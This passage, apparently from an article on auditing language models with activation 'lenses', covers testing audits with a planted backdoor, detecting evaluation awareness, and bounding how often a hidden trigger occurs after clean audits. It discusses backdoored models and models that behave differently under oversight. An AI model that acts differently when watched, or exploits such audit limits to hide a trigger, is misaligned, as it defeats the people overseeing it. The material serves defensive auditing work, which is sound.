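4. **Test a known case.** Train a copy of the model with a harmless backdoor, fit the basis without showing it the trigger, and check whether the audit detects the backdoor when the trigger appears. Without such a test, the auditor can't say how much a clean result is worth.
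5. **Report the fitting dataset.** State its sources, languages, number of prompts and their length, along with the type of average, the target layer and the cut-off. Publish the prompts if possible, so that others can repeat the fit.

He and colleagues propose a more specific test for audits that look for evaluation awareness. The auditor would fit several lenses, each on a different set of texts. The sets would match in language and tasks but differ in how often they discuss oversight. The auditor would then decode the same activations with each lens and compare how strongly oversight-related features contribute to the choice between two actions, such as checking a result and assuming it is correct.

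If those contributions rise with the amount of oversight text in the fitting dataset, part of the apparent awareness comes from the lens. He and colleagues would also vary the oversight cues in the prompts to see whether the contributions change with the model's choices. This would help interpret results like those of Donnelly and colleagues, where the J-lens might have failed because of its fitting dataset, the chosen words or the model itself.

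### What an auditor may conclude

If a lens shows "secretly" while a model writes code, the auditor has a reason to investigate. The evidence of a real problem is stronger if the word also appears with lenses fitted on other data but not in a comparable model without the suspected behaviour. It is stronger still if changing the activation along the word's direction changes what the model does. A high outside share is evidence only that the model is sensitive on this input to directions the basis leaves out, not that the resulting behaviour is harmful.

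If the audit finds nothing, the auditor can put a limit on how common the behaviour is, but only for the kind of inputs tested. Suppose the audit recognises the behaviour in a share $s$ of the prompts that trigger it. If $n$ randomly chosen prompts all look clean, then with 95% confidence the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour is at most about

$$\frac{3}{ns}.$$

If an audit that catches half of all cases finds 1,000 prompts clean, the upper limit on how often prompts trigger the behaviour is 0.6%. In a service that handles a million prompts a day, up to 6,000 could still trigger it. The same audit would need about 60,000 clean prompts to rule out a trigger that occurs in one prompt in 10,000. The auditor can estimate $s$, the fraction of cases the audit catches, only by testing known cases, and a natural backdoor may be harder to detect than a planted one.

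This limit also holds only if future prompts resemble the tested ones. An attacker who knows the secret phrase can put it in every prompt, even if it is rare in ordinary use.
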